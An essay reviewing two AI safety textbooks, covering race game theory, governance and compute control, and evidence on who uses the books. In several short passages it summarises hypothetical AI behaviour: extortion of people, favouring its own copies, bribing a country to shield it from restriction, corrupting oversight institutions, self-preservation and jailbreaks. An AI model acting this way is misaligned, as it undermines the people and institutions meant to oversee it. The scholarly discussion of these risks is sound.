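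Hendrycks applies the prisoner's dilemma to the release of chatbots. Some companies held theirs back for safety reasons, then rushed to release them once competitors had done so. That behaviour fits either game, so it doesn't show which one AI companies are playing.

### Penalties and repeated play

One solution is for a government to change the payoffs by fining labs that race. With a fine of 1.5, racing gives 2.5 against a careful rival and 0.5 against a racing one, so being careful is better in both cases. With these payoffs, any certain fine above 1 is enough. But if inspectors catch only half the labs that race, the average fine falls to 0.75 and racing is again the better choice. The fine would then have to be above 2.

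The penalty also has to apply to both labs. If lab B is abroad and escapes it, lab A is careful and gets 1, while lab B races and gets 4. Lab A was better off with no rule, when it got 2. This helps explain why companies resist rules that don't bind their foreign rivals.

A penalty can also be big enough to make the good outcome stable but too small to remove the bad one. Hendrycks adds three years in jail for any suspect who confesses. A suspect who expects the other to stay silent then does best by staying silent too. But a suspect who expects the other to confess still gets six years by confessing and eight by staying silent, so the game becomes a stag hunt. Only a penalty of more than five years would make silence the better choice whatever the other suspect does.

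Both labs would also be careful if each cared enough about the other's result. With the payoffs in the table, each would have to give its rival's result more than half the weight of its own, which is a lot to ask of competing companies.

When labs compete over repeated rounds, each can respond to what its rival did earlier. Suppose a lab that races once can expect its rival to race in every later round. It gains 1 now and loses 1 in each round that follows, so racing gains it nothing overall if there is always at least an even chance of another round. But if both labs know which round is the last, neither has a reason to be careful in it. They then have no reason to be careful in the round before, and so on back to the start. This could be a serious problem in AI, because a lab may believe that the first company to build a very powerful system will win for good, and so treat the current round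 as the last.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod held tournaments in which strategies played the repeated game against each other. The winner was often tit-for-tat, a very simple strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move. Over six rounds with the labs' payoffs, a tit-for-tat lab gets 11 against a lab that always races, which gets 14. But two tit-for-tat labs get 18 each, while two labs that always race get 12 each. Tit-for-tat therefore does better on average than always racing if more than a fifth of the labs it meets also play tit-for-tat.

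Hendrycks warns against concluding that nice strategies always win. An extortionist strategy mostly copies its partner but sometimes defects unprovoked, just rarely enough that the partner still does best by cooperating. Extortionists do badly against each other, so they seldom win tournaments, but they can do well when they are rare. He also imagines AI systems that threaten to torture huge numbers of simulated minds. That scenario requires conscious software as well as extortion, and is much more speculative than the rest of the chapter.

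### Races between companies and between countries

Hendrycks describes corporate races with an "attrition" model, a kind of auction in which companies bid the amount of risk they will accept. The highest bidder wins the market unless a catastrophe happens, and the losers bear the risk too. In this model, two equally well-informed companies accept up to a 33% chance of a catastrophe that is as bad for them as winning is good.

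He calls this a toy model, and the 33% is not a forecast. The figure depends on how bad the company thinks the catastrophe would be. A company certain to beat its rivals would break even at a 50% risk if the catastrophe were as bad as victory is good, but at 10% if it were nine times as bad. Real companies might also take more risk than the model predicts, because those that underestimate the danger will bid highest.

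He explains competition between countries with the security dilemma, in which one country arms to defend itself, its neighbour sees a threat and arms too, and both end up less safe. Each country might let its AI systems retaliate without waiting for a person to decide, since a slower response could mean defeat. A single false alarm could then start a "flash war" that spreads before anyone can stop it. Having soldiers carry out the orders might not help much, because they would have to disobey an instruction to retaliate in order to stop the war. The dilemma can also work in reverse, since a country that sees others regulating AI strictly may conclude that it can safely do the same.

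More players make cooperation harder. Suppose each lab gains *b* when the others all behave safely, and loses *c* by behaving safely itself. A lab that behaves safely then gets *b* − *c*, while one that doesn't gets *b*. In a large group, one lab's contribution to safety barely changes the total, so each has a reason to free ride. Hendrycks describes two remedies: social pressure, such as damage to a free rider's reputation, and outside rules.

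### Cooperation, conflict and evolution

Hendrycks takes five explanations of cooperation, mostly from biology, and asks how each might work among AI systems. In the table, *c* is what the helper loses by doing a favour and *b* is what the recipient gains from it.

| Mechanism | When it supports cooperation | How it could go wrong with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reciprocity: the recipient may return the favour | The chance of meeting again is above c/b | AI systems prefer each other, because people return favours slowly |
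| Indirect reciprocity: helping earns a good reputation | The chance of knowing someone's reputation is above c/b | AI systems threaten people's reputations to get what they want |
| Group selection: cooperative groups beat the others | b/c is above 1 + n/m, for m groups of up to n members | AI systems treat people as outsiders |
| Kin selection: relatives help each other | Relatedness is above c/b | AI systems favour their own copies |
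| Institutions: an outside body rewards or punishes | The incentives outweigh the gain from defecting | AI systems corrupt the institution or take it over |

If a favour costs 1 and is worth 5, for instance, a 20% chance of meeting again is the break-even point.

The last column is the most useful part because it shows how cooperation can make AI less safe, when many people assume that more cooperative AI must be safer. Hendrycks imagines that an AI system has caused a disaster and that every country would benefit if all of them restricted such systems. The AI offers a reward to the first country that protects it. One country accepts, the others see the balance of power shifting, and more of them follow. Each country is cooperating with the AI, but together their deals defeat the restriction that would have benefited them all.

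His example of cooperation between companies is a clause in OpenAI's charter. In it, OpenAI commits to stop competing with any safety-conscious developer that shares its values and is close to building AI with general human-level abilities, and to start helping that developer instead.

His numerical example of an institution has a mistake. It is supposed to show that two countries will fight unless some authority punishes aggression. But in the table without the authority, peace is worth 105 to each country and a successful attack only 10, so two peaceful countries have no reason to attack. In the table with the authority, peace is worth 5. If it were also worth 5 in the first table, attacking would be the dominant strategy there, and the penalties in the second table would make peace dominant, as he intends.

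The discussion of conflict starts with the point that fighting wastes resources, so both sides should usually prefer some deal to a fight. Suppose a customer who trips in a shop has a 60% chance of winning $40,000 in court, and each side would pay $10,000 in legal fees. The customer expects to gain $14,000 from a trial and the owner expects to lose $34,000, so any settlement between those amounts is better for both than a trial.

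Bad information can remove that range. If the customer puts the customer's chance of winning at 90% and the owner puts it at 30%, the customer will accept only a settlement above $26,000 and the owner will pay no more than $22,000, so they go to court. Deals also fail when one side can't credibly promise to keep them. A country that expects its rival to gain a large lead in AI may attack now because the rival can't credibly promise not to use that lead later. Other causes of conflict include the advantage of striking first, goods that can't be divided, and inequality.

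The last part of the chapter applies natural selection to AI. Selection occurs wherever things vary, variants pass on their traits, and some variants spread more than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet these conditions and that selection will favour selfish systems. He also worries that parts of a system may pursue their own interests against those of the whole, much as a government department might.

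The second half of this argument is weaker than the first, because the conditions show that selection will happen but not which traits will win. Developers decide which models to copy, and customers mostly want models that do as they ask, so the process may be closer to dog breeding than to evolution in the wild. Still, developers under competitive pressure may not choose very carefully. In the online edition, Hendrycks covers more of the theory in appendices on evolutionary game theory and conflict within systems.

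### The CAIS textbook's governance chapter

Chapter 8 is shorter, at 49 pages, and covers ways to change the incentives that chapter 7 describes. The page counts below are approximate.

| Level | Pages | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 5 | AI's effect on growth |
| Distribution | 11 | Access to AI; power among AI systems |
| Corporate | 4 | Legal structure, ownership, organisation, assurance |
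| National | 8 | Standards, liability, targeted taxes, public ownership, resilience, not falling behind, information security |
| International | 9 | Forms of governance, four questions for regulation, contents of agreements |
| Compute | 6 | Why computing power matters; why it is possible to control |

**Growth and distribution.** Hendrycks gives the most space to distribution, which he divides into access to powerful AI and the distribution of power among AI systems. In terms of the two-lab game, growth affects how much the players could win, and distribution affects how many players there are.

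**Corporate governance.** A company's legal form and ownership affect what its managers want, so they could determine whether a lab's payoff from racing alone is 4 or only 2.5. Assurance means checking that the company does what it says, and it matters most in a stag hunt.

**National governance.** Liability makes developers pay for the harm they cause, and a targeted tax can make a risky activity more expensive. Both work like the fine in the two-lab example. Resilience limits the damage after something goes wrong, and information security makes models harder to steal. The aim of "not falling behind" conflicts with these measures, since a government that wants to keep up with its rivals has a reason to let its companies race. Chapter 7 explains why that aim is hard to combine with caution.

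**International governance.** Agreements between countries deal with the case where lab B is abroad, but each country needs a way to check that the others comply. Clawdemy's study notes on the chapter compare AI with nuclear weapons, whose use anyone can detect but whose development is difficult to confirm. Outsiders can see only some uses of AI, and confirming its development may be even harder. According to the notes, the chapter presents verification as an unsolved problem.

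### Why AI is hard to regulate

*Governance* (Martinet, Grey and Cizem), the fourth chapter of the Atlas, starts with how AI differs from other technologies. Regulators usually deal with one use at a time, such as medicines or cars, but the same AI model may help a doctor, a trader and a criminal. AI can also produce new information at enormous scale, and a capable system might work around the rules itself.

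They draw three regulatory problems from this:

- Developers can't fully predict what a model will be able to do, a problem that the Atlas also lists among its risk amplifiers.
- A model that seems safe at release may become dangerous later, when users find prompts that get past its safeguards or connect it to other tools.
- Models spread easily. Within weeks of Meta's release of Llama 2, there were thousands of modified versions, some without the safety features.

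Martinet and colleagues call containment "nearly impossible" and then list six ways to slow the spread, including staged releases, better security and limits on chip exports. These positions are compatible if slowing the spread gives society time to prepare, but a reader could easily miss the difference between slowing the spread and containing it.

The Atlas has only a few paragraphs on competition between labs. They compare the race to a prisoner's dilemma and link to the CAIS textbook for an explanation of the game. One figure shows how to extort an opponent, although the surrounding text never mentions extortion.

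One remedy the Atlas offers is a "snap-back" limit, which a country publishes in advance but which takes effect only when other countries adopt matching limits. In the two-lab game, this leaves two possible outcomes. Either both labs are careful and get 3 each, or both race and get 2 each, so neither risks getting 1 by being careful while the other races. The limit works only if each side can see what the other is doing.

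### What governments can regulate

According to Martinet and colleagues, a good target for regulation is measurable, controllable and meaningful, which means it affects what AI systems can do. Computing power meets all three criteria.

Data clearly meets only the last criterion. Training data affects how a model behaves, and removing technical material about biological weapons might make the model less dangerous. But regulators can count data much more easily than they can judge its contents, and anyone with a copy can make another. The Atlas therefore discusses data in an appendix.

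Deployment is a third target, where regulators could require checks before a release, monitoring afterwards, and a plan for withdrawing the model if necessary. Many of these measures currently depend on companies' own frontier safety frameworks, which set out what a company will do as its models become more dangerous. A framework might name an ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and commit the company to pause if a model gains it before the safeguards are ready. Twelve companies had published a framework by March 2025.

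The Atlas describes these frameworks, including a system with three lines of defence: the developers, a separate risk team, and internal auditors who report to the board. It also covers their limits. A company can rewrite its own policy when safety conflicts with profit. Companies usually use their most advanced models internally before anyone outside knows about them, often with less scrutiny than a public release would get. Some researchers want numerical limits like those in other industries that risk catastrophes, where the maximum tolerable chance of disaster ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion per year. AI companies would first need a way to estimate such small chances.

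International rules matter because a country with strict rules can't protect itself from a model built in a country with lax ones. Martinet and colleagues give two reasons for optimism in their Atlas chapter. First, companies that want to sell in Europe may follow European rules everywhere, because running two versions of a product is expensive. Second, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, nearly 80 years after the first ones were built. Martinet and colleagues credit this partly to treaties and norms, but they also point out that AI models are much easier to copy than bombs.

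### Three building blocks for national rules

The Atlas team divides national regulation into safety standards, regulatory visibility and compliance. An older web version, CeSIA's *National Governance*, has the plainest explanation.

**Safety standards** define what being careful means. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the most powerful models. Developers need to know what counts as adequate and how to prove they meet that level. A standard could specify how to encrypt a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and who may access them.

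**Regulatory visibility** is a government's ability to find out what developers are doing. One tool is outside testing, which requires testers to have access to the model, independence from the company, and enough money and expertise, and to actively look for problems. Other tools include a register of models and reports of serious incidents. Aviation has a confidential system that lets people report near misses without being punished, but near misses are harder to define in AI.

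**Compliance** mechanisms enforce the rules. Martinet and colleagues describe a licensing scheme in which a developer must submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its AI system is safe enough to release. The regulator could later audit the developer and withdraw the licence. Under the EU's law, fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

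The two-lab game shows why a government needs a standard, visibility and enforcement. Without a standard, nobody can say which lab is racing. Without visibility, the expected penalty may be too small to deter racing, and without enforcement there is no penalty. The Atlas doesn't connect the game to these three requirements, and the CAIS textbook presents the game but covers regulators in less detail, so the two chapters work well together.

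### Controlling computing power

Both books argue that governments can influence AI through compute, the specialised chips and data centres that developers need to train and run large models. Hendrycks calls it indispensable for developing and deploying AI. Governments can track it because it is physical, restrict it because its owner can keep others from using it, and measure it because it comes in countable units. The Atlas makes nearly the same argument, drawing part of it from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper it often cites. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, GovAI's summary of the paper, also describes compute as excludable and quantifiable.

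The Atlas explains the practical steps in more detail:

1. Governments control the supply. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes the most advanced ones, and ASML is the only company that makes the machines TSMC needs. A government therefore has to deal with only a few companies.
2. Regulators look for large training runs. These can use hundreds of megawatts of electricity and produce distinctive network traffic.
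3. A large enough run triggers extra duties. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, and a US order, since revoked, used 10^26.
4. Cloud companies check who their biggest customers are, as banks do to prevent money laundering.
5. In future, the chips themselves might record how people use them, confirm their location or refuse unauthorised work.

The first four steps mostly need legal authority and cooperation from companies, while the fifth needs more research. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the source of this argument, also warns that some of these ideas are much closer to ready than others.

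The main limit of compute thresholds is that the amount of computing used in training is only a rough guide to danger. Martinet and colleagues point out that Llama-3 8B performs better than Falcon 180B, a far larger model. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, a model that needs 10^25 operations today would need about a ninth as many in two years, well below the EU's threshold. A model trained on biological data might be dangerous at any size. Developers can also improve a model after training, or perhaps spread the training across many small sites. The Atlas team concludes that thresholds should work as a first screen to decide which models deserve a closer look. This seems right, but regulators would still need another way to find dangerous models below the threshold.

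In the CAIS textbook, the clearest limit on compute control is verification. According to Clawdemy's summary, the chapter treats chip production and data centres as AI's equivalent of uranium enrichment. The analogy supports controlling the supply, but a data centre can also do a lot of harmless work, so finding one reveals less than finding an enrichment plant.

Compute controls work best when few companies control the supply, and they may help keep it concentrated. Companies already own more than 80% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Martinet and colleagues worry that strict rules would add to their advantage. Academics who can't afford enough computing power can't independently check the largest models. Governments would also gain power, since an authority that can refuse permission to train a model can refuse it to critics and rivals. GovAI calls compute governance a "double-edged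 sword" for similar reasons.

Hendrycks discusses who should have access to AI in a separate, longer section on distribution. That suits a general reader, because the question would remain even if nobody regulated chips. The Atlas discusses the drawback of regulating chips alongside the policy itself, which is more useful to someone deciding whether to support it.

### Where each book takes a side

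The Atlas insists that voluntary promises by companies aren't enough for systemic risks. It also calls for companies, governments and international bodies to act at the same time, because companies know most about their models, governments have legal authority, and only international bodies can deal with rivalry between countries. The chapter's conclusion says the evidence makes the case for comprehensive governance "definitively". That claim is too strong, because most of the chapter describes proposals, and the same conclusion says the next few years will reveal what works.

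Martinet and colleagues don't say what AI companies owe to workers who lose their jobs, or how governments should tax and share the gains. They describe seven functions that international bodies could perform, from scientific reports to emergency response, but don't choose a set of institutions. They think existing regulators may be enough in some cases but governments will need new ones in others.

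Hendrycks argues that competition, left alone, will push companies and countries towards outcomes they don't want, and that neither smarter AI nor more cooperative AI will necessarily prevent this. He favours institutions that change the incentives, but warns that these institutions may be corrupt or inefficient. His models don't show how large the penalties would need to be, because that depends on payoffs nobody has measured.

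The two textbooks differ most in scope on military AI. The Atlas sets it aside as a separate subject, though it says in its section on races that national security makes them worse. Hendrycks covers autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and automated retaliation, so his book is the better starting point for a reader interested mainly in rivalry between governments.

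## Who uses the books and what is known about the results

Most users on record read one of the textbooks for a course, usually with a discussion group. Both publishers report how many students they have reached, but neither appears to have published a test of what those students learned.

### The CAIS course and its offshoots

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) teaches from its textbook in a free online course that people must apply to join. The first session, in autumn 2024, had 240 participants, according to CAIS's *AISN #45* (2024). The second ran from 19 February to 9 May 2025. CAIS planned it to take about five hours a week for 12 weeks, so that participants could fit it around a full-time job or degree (*AI Safety Newsletter #46*).

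Participants spend the last four weeks on a project, which leaves about 40 hours for reading and discussion. At 20 pages an hour, reading all 544 pages of the printed book would take about 27 hours and still leave about an hour and a half a week for discussion.

CAIS also looks for students in particular professions. In May 2025, Anders Edson of CAIS sent *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals* (Edson, 2025) to the European Political Science Association's mailing list, inviting academics and professionals in political science and international relations to apply for the summer session. Edson argued that AI could upset the balance of power between countries, and that these people already knew how to help shape international norms. Edson wrote again in October to recruit for a session from November 2025 to February 2026, which offered a certificate to anyone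 who completed it. Political scientists are a sensible group to approach, since the book has long chapters on collective action and governance.

The projects give some idea of who takes part. The *Featured Projects* page of the book's website lists eight that CAIS chose from the spring and summer sessions of 2025. Alexander Golubski looked at whether China might centralise its computing power by 2030, Joseph Chiarenzelli wrote about how insiders could help make AI safe, and Sachit Malik worked on detecting attacks that hijack a system of several AI agents. Nate Sharpe's project was titled "What if we just…didn't build AGI?" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks.) About half of the eight involve technical work on AI models, which is a lot for a course meant for people without a technical background. But these are the projects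 CAIS liked best, and the rest may be different.

Other groups have adapted the course. AISIG, an AI safety group in Groningen, in the Netherlands, announced its own version for 2024–25 on its *Courses* page. Over two years it had taught more than 40 students using AI Safety Fundamentals, the course built on linked readings. It switched because the CAIS course also covers malicious use, accidents and people's growing dependence on AI. The group planned separate technical and governance cohorts, each with two to four hours of reading and two hours of discussion a week. The technical cohort would get extra sessions on subjects such as complex systems and adversarial attacks, and the governance cohort more case studies.

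Teachers can also use the book without joining any course. In June 2025, Connor Smith, a programme manager at CAIS, promoted it to an online group of researchers interested in AI and social choice (the study of how groups make decisions). He offered lecture slides and other teaching materials and mentioned the free audiobook (Smith, 2025, *AI Safety & Society Textbook*). There are no public figures for how many teachers use the slides or how many people listen to the audiobook.

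In October 2026, CAIS added a much shorter option. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, announced a free introduction to AI safety on Coursera, a large platform for online courses. It has three modules:

1. What AI can do today and what drives its progress
2. The major risks
3. Strategies for governance

Judging by these topics, the course leaves out most of the ethics and safety engineering, which are among the most distinctive parts of the textbook. The course is probably the best starting point for someone who wants a quick, current overview and doesn't need the mathematics. Hendrycks gives no enrolment figure on the book's website, and the course was less than two months old at the start of December 2026. Even a large enrolment figure would not show that many people had completed the course, because most people who sign up for free online courses never finish them.

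### Where people study the Atlas

The Atlas reaches most of its known students through courses that other organisations run. The student numbers below come from the team's 2025 funding appeal and CeSIA's impact page. The course formats come mostly from AI Safety Atlas' *AI Safety Courses*, a list of past and present courses that use the text.

| Programme | Format | Students |
|---|---|---|
| ML4Good | Ten-day bootcamps | 250 a year |
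| ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay | Seven two-hour sessions and a project | About 100 a year |
| University of British Columbia (UBC), Vancouver | Seven-week reading group | 30 to 50 per cohort |
| AI Safety Collab | Eight weeks, then an optional four-week project | About 80 by early 2025; more than 300 in the second quarter of 2025 |

ML4Good began in Europe and has since held bootcamps in Latin America, Canada and Asia, including one on governance. AI Safety Collab is an international programme that local groups can join. Groups in London, Norway and Hungary have taken part, along with a Russian-speaking group called the Paperclip Minimizers.

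The Atlas team helps people start new courses by offering discussion guides and certificates that carry the names of CeSIA and the Atlas. The rules for a certificate vary, but students commonly have to attend at least 80% of the sessions, read the text, join the discussions and submit a final project.

In its funding appeal on Manifund, the team described the Atlas's growth as largely "organic", because it had spent nothing on marketing and course organisers were choosing the book on merit. That is a fair description of some courses. At UBC, the organiser Josh Thorsteinson chose the Atlas for an introductory technical course, and the group then decided to use it again. But about three quarters of the students listed in the appeal were at ENS and ML4Good, where Atlas authors have taught. Segerie taught at both, and Jeanne Salle teaches AI safety at ENS Ulm. These courses are therefore weaker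 evidence that outsiders prefer the Atlas.

The Atlas has also been used outside teaching. *GRASP*, a project at the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai, matches AI risks with tools for dealing with them. According to *AI safety solutions mapping*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, the project builds on the Atlas and on MIT's AI Risk Repository. CeSIA supervises the project's technical work, so it was partly reusing its own material.

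### People reached, enrolled and finished

The publishers produced all the main totals themselves.

| Book | Number | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS textbook | 240 | Autumn 2024 | Participants in the first session |
| CAIS textbook | More than 500 | June 2025 | Students taught in the online course |
| The Atlas | More than 400 | Early 2025 | Students in courses using the text |
| The Atlas | More than 1,000 | About mid-2025 | Students "directly reached" |
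| The Atlas | 7,300 a year | About mid-2025 | A projection of independent readers |

None of these figures is a count of people who finished a course or a book. Smith gave the CAIS total of 500 on 27 June 2025, four days after the planned start of the summer session. If it included that session, some of those students had barely begun. The total is probably higher now, since CAIS planned another session for that winter, but its *Field Building Projects* page links to impact reports only for 2023 and 2024, which are too early to confirm this.

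The Atlas's early total is also hard to interpret. The team wrote in the appeal that more than 400 students had adopted the text "in just six months". The individual programmes add up to between 460 and 480, but the figures for ML4Good and ENS cover a whole year, and halving them would reduce the total to about 300. The claim could still be right, because the students may not have been spread evenly over the year, but 400 looks more like a yearly figure.

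CeSIA later reported about 150 university students a year and more than 550 in AI safety groups, or roughly 700 altogether, so the figure of more than 1,000 seems to be a running total. Counts for AI Safety Collab also vary. CeSIA reports more than 300 students in the programme in the second quarter of 2025, while the AI Safety Atlas course list describes a cohort of 236 people from more than 30 countries as record-breaking. The larger number may include local groups that the list shows separately, and may also include people who signed up but never came.

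The figure of 7,300 is the team's forecast from website analytics. Analytics software usually can't distinguish someone who read a chapter carefully from someone who left after a paragraph, and it may count a person twice if they use both a phone and a laptop. CeSIA's description of the figure mentions both independent learners and students, so some of these readers may already be in the course totals.

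A better record would follow people from application to completion. The organisers of the *Better Futures Fellowship*, a nine-week programme on how to improve the long-term future, come closer to this. They report 2,361 applicants, more than 1,000 participants and 173 trained facilitators over 11 rounds of "various AI safety courses", but not how many people finished. These figures appear to be AI Safety Collab's, and some of the courses may not have used the Atlas. Counting applicants instead of participants would roughly double the number of people reported.

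Certificates would be an easy way to fill the gap. Both books have courses that award them, so the organisers must already know roughly how many people met the requirements. If 1,000 people enrol and 300 earn a certificate, the course may still be worthwhile, but 300 is a better estimate of how many people studied the material properly. (Some of the others will have learned a lot without bothering with the final project.)

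### The intended readers and the actual ones

CAIS presents its textbook as suitable for people without a technical background, and Grey and colleagues say the Atlas offers learning paths "for every skill level". The people who take the courses are a narrower group. Most of the Atlas's known students are at university or trying to enter the field. The course at ENS is part of a master's programme in mathematics and machine learning, and the organiser at UBC describes the course there as a technical introduction.

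In *Fundamentals of Safe AI* (2025), AI Safety India, another group that has used the Atlas, invited students, engineers, researchers and people early in their careers to apply. Applicants had to be able to spend six to ten hours a week on the course. The organisers planned to choose among them based on motivation, thoughtfulness and readiness to contribute to discussions.

Selection of this kind makes sense for a discussion group, because one person who hasn't done the reading can spoil the session. CAIS and the Groningen group also select their students. But success in these courses is weak evidence of how well the books would work for a retired nurse or a local councillor who wanted to understand the news. Applicants willing to give up five or more hours a week are already unusually interested, and a good facilitator can explain whatever the text leaves unclear.

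CAIS has probably done more than the other publisher to look for readers outside computer science, since it wrote directly to political scientists. But a professor of international relations who has never trained a neural network is still an expert reader in most respects. Neither publisher has reported how many of its students had no technical background.

General readers may be using the books on their own. If the Atlas's forecast is roughly right, it has about ten independent readers for every student in a course. CeSIA mentions messages of thanks from readers around the world, including some in Moscow, Brazil and Canada, but such messages come from people who liked the book enough to write. Less is known about independent readers than about any other group.

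### Ratings and testimonials

The Atlas team asks students to rate each chapter overall and to say how clear it was and how well they understood it. In early 2025, the newer chapters averaged 4.2 out of 5 and the older ones 3.7. The team's target was 4.5 for understanding and for how likely readers were to recommend the text.

These are decent scores, and the gap between them helps the writers decide which chapters to revise. But the appeal doesn't give the number of respondents. If ten people rated a chapter, five of them could account for the entire half-point gap by each giving one point more. Readers who gave up halfway may not have rated the chapter. The newer chapters also cover different subjects, which students may have found more interesting.

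People can also give high ratings to material that leaves them with mistaken beliefs. Alejandro Acelas, who was planning to use material from the risks chapter at a bootcamp, watched a talk based on the chapter and found the talk very clear. But in a comment on the appeal, Acelas pointed out that the speaker had left out important facts about two biosecurity studies. In the chatbot demonstration, which the Atlas also describes, the students' plans contained serious errors and would not have worked. In the other study, the students who managed to order genetic material from the 1918 flu virus had help from a leading expert in getting past the screening. A newcomer could have given the talk the top rating and come away thinking such an attack was much easier than it is.

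This is the most useful comment on the appeal because it is specific enough to act on. Most of the others are short and warm, as expected on a page where people go to support a project. One supporter had hardly read the Atlas but admired Grey's presentations.

CeSIA quotes three people on its impact page, and all three also appear in the appeal. One, a student, was reading the Atlas for the first time and looked forward to reading more. The researcher Maxime Riche had read part of the evaluations chapter and found it a good, clear introduction. Thorsteinson called the Atlas "the best and most up-to-date resource" of its kind that he knew.

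Teachers' comments are more informative. Camille Berger, who helped to lead the ENS course while the Atlas was still in development, wrote that the discussion guide "did most of the heavy-lifting". Several organisers have chosen the Atlas again after seeing a class work through it, which is probably the best evidence so far that it is useful. Their decisions are better evidence of how easy it is to teach from than of how much students remember, because a free text with a ready-made guide would be attractive even if students learned only a little more from it than from the alternatives.

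The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has published less feedback from students. In a comment under its 2024 review, one participant thanked CAIS for a course that "helped me grow my understanding of the field". The participants' projects are stronger evidence, because someone who can write a useful paper on China's computing power clearly understands part of the subject, though some participants could perhaps have written the same paper before they joined. The review also quotes praise for the book from Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who is well qualified to judge its accuracy but much less qualified to judge how it reads to a beginner.

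The *Better Futures Fellowship* organisers also report an average recommendation score of 8.97 out of 10 from participants in their 11 earlier rounds. This score is very high, but it has the same weaknesses as the chapter ratings and combines courses with different readings. It may also be due in large part to the facilitators and other participants.

### A small outcome study of another course

The evidence is slightly better for *We Are AI*, a free public course from New York University (NYU). It covers how AI systems use data, where bias comes from and what ordinary people can do about it, so it only partly overlaps with the two textbooks. It has five 90-minute sessions and no homework. Participants learn together in a "learning circle" whose leader doesn't need to be an expert.

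*We Are AI* (Stoyanovich, Lewis and colleagues, 2025) reports on surveys from before and after two rounds of the course in 2023. Librarians and other professional staff, 15 in New York and 26 at NYU's campus in Abu Dhabi, rated their own understanding of AI out of 10.

| | New York, summer 2023 | Abu Dhabi, autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 15 | 26 |
| Completed the first survey | 13 | 21 |
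| Completed both surveys | 12 | 18 |
| Average rating before | 4.08 | 4.19 |
| Average rating after | 6.33 | 5.89 |
| Gain | 2.25 | 1.70 |

This is more informative than a course rating because it includes a starting point. Stoyanovich and colleagues also asked what people still found difficult. Most described their understanding of algorithms as only fuzzy or moderate, which a satisfaction score probably would not have shown.

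The study measures how much people thought they understood, which may not match what they learned. Confidence can rise faster than knowledge, and it can also fall, since people who learn more about a subject may realise how little they knew. The study also had no comparison group. ChatGPT was widely covered in the news in 2023, so some participants might have felt better informed by the end even without the course.

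Some people also did not complete both surveys. Stoyanovich and colleagues give completion rates of 92.3% and 85.7%, but these are shares of the people who filled in the first survey. Of everyone on the course, 80% completed both surveys in New York and 69% in Abu Dhabi.

The "before" and "after" averages from Abu Dhabi don't seem to cover the same people either. If everyone gave a whole-number rating, 21 people could have averaged 4.19, but 18 people could not. The "before" figure therefore probably includes three people who never completed the second survey. If all three had rated themselves at 1, the other 18 would have started at about 4.7, and their average gain would be about 1.2 instead of 1.7. Understanding probably still rose, but it is unclear by how much.

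The textbook courses could measure their results better without much expense by giving students the same short test before and after the course, with questions about the ideas themselves. For example, a student could read about a new case of proxy gaming and explain what went wrong. The organisers could adapt the quizzes already in the CAIS textbook. They would also need to include people who dropped out, and to test everyone again a few months later.

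When a course has more suitable applicants than places, its organisers could choose among them by lottery, then give the same test to those who got a place and those who didn't. With 64 people in each group, this trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, a moderate effect in education. A single large cohort of AI Safety Collab has more than enough people for this.

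A trial could also check the Atlas team's main argument for funding, which is that a clear explanation saves each reader time. Assuming it saves one hour per student, 400 students would save 400 hours. Organisers could give half of the discussion groups the Atlas and the other half a list of linked readings on the same topic, then compare how long each group took and how well it did on the test.

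## How the textbooks compare with reading lists built from forum posts

A reading list is a syllabus that links to separate posts, papers and videos by many authors. Before the textbooks appeared, most introductory courses on AI safety used one, and many still do. Reading lists are usually free too, so newcomers can choose either, and their choice affects which topics they learn about.

### The three forums

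Much of the early writing on AI safety appeared on three websites instead of in journals. LessWrong, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, is a discussion site about reasoning and AI where anyone can post. The Alignment Forum is for technical research. Only approved members can post there directly, and their posts also appear on LessWrong. The Effective Altruism Forum belongs to a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has more posts about careers, funding and policy. Readers of all three sites vote on posts and argue with the author in the comments.

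Votes help newcomers find popular posts but are a poor guide to what a beginner needs. LessWrong's *AI Safety Public Materials* collects posts meant for people outside the field, with scores from −20 to 241. The highest score went to a two-minute post suggesting slow-motion videos as a way to imagine how humans might look to a fast AI. An early version of the Atlas's chapter on specification, which takes 31 minutes to read, scored 32. Short posts get more readers, so a writer who wants recognition has little reason to spend weeks on a careful explanation.

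### The 2021 programme

In 2020, the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge, England, was a discussion group that read one paper or post at a time. Regular members had large gaps in their knowledge, and newcomers often left because they lacked the background. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, offered to put together an ordered syllabus, and the local effective altruism group built a course called AGI Safety Fundamentals around it.

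The summer 2021 round had 168 participants and 28 facilitators. After an introduction to machine learning, participants spent seven weeks reading for about two hours a week and discussing the material for an hour and a half in groups of about five. They could then spend four weeks on a project.

Ngo (2021), in *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, published the readings for the next round. The second week covers how AI systems might develop goals that people don't want. Ngo introduces the topic in a few paragraphs and then sets four readings, which should take just under two hours:

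1. An article by Krakovna and colleagues gives examples of systems that exploited badly designed rewards (15 minutes).
2. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a system might learn the wrong goal even from the right reward (30 minutes).
3. Nick Bostrom argues in a book chapter that almost any goal would give a powerful AI reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources (45 minutes).
4. Joe Carlsmith examines what would make an AI system goal-directed in a worrying way, and why people might build one (25 minutes).

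The readings come from a company blog, a research paper, a book and a long report, each written with different assumptions about the reader. The participant has to connect them, with help from Ngo's introduction, the discussion prompts and the facilitator.

About 71% of the summer 2021 participants attended at least three quarters of the discussions. Roughly half filled in a feedback form, and many of them valued having an overview of the field and a weekly reason to read. They also reported spending an average of 4.8 hours a week on the course, compared with the planned 3.5.

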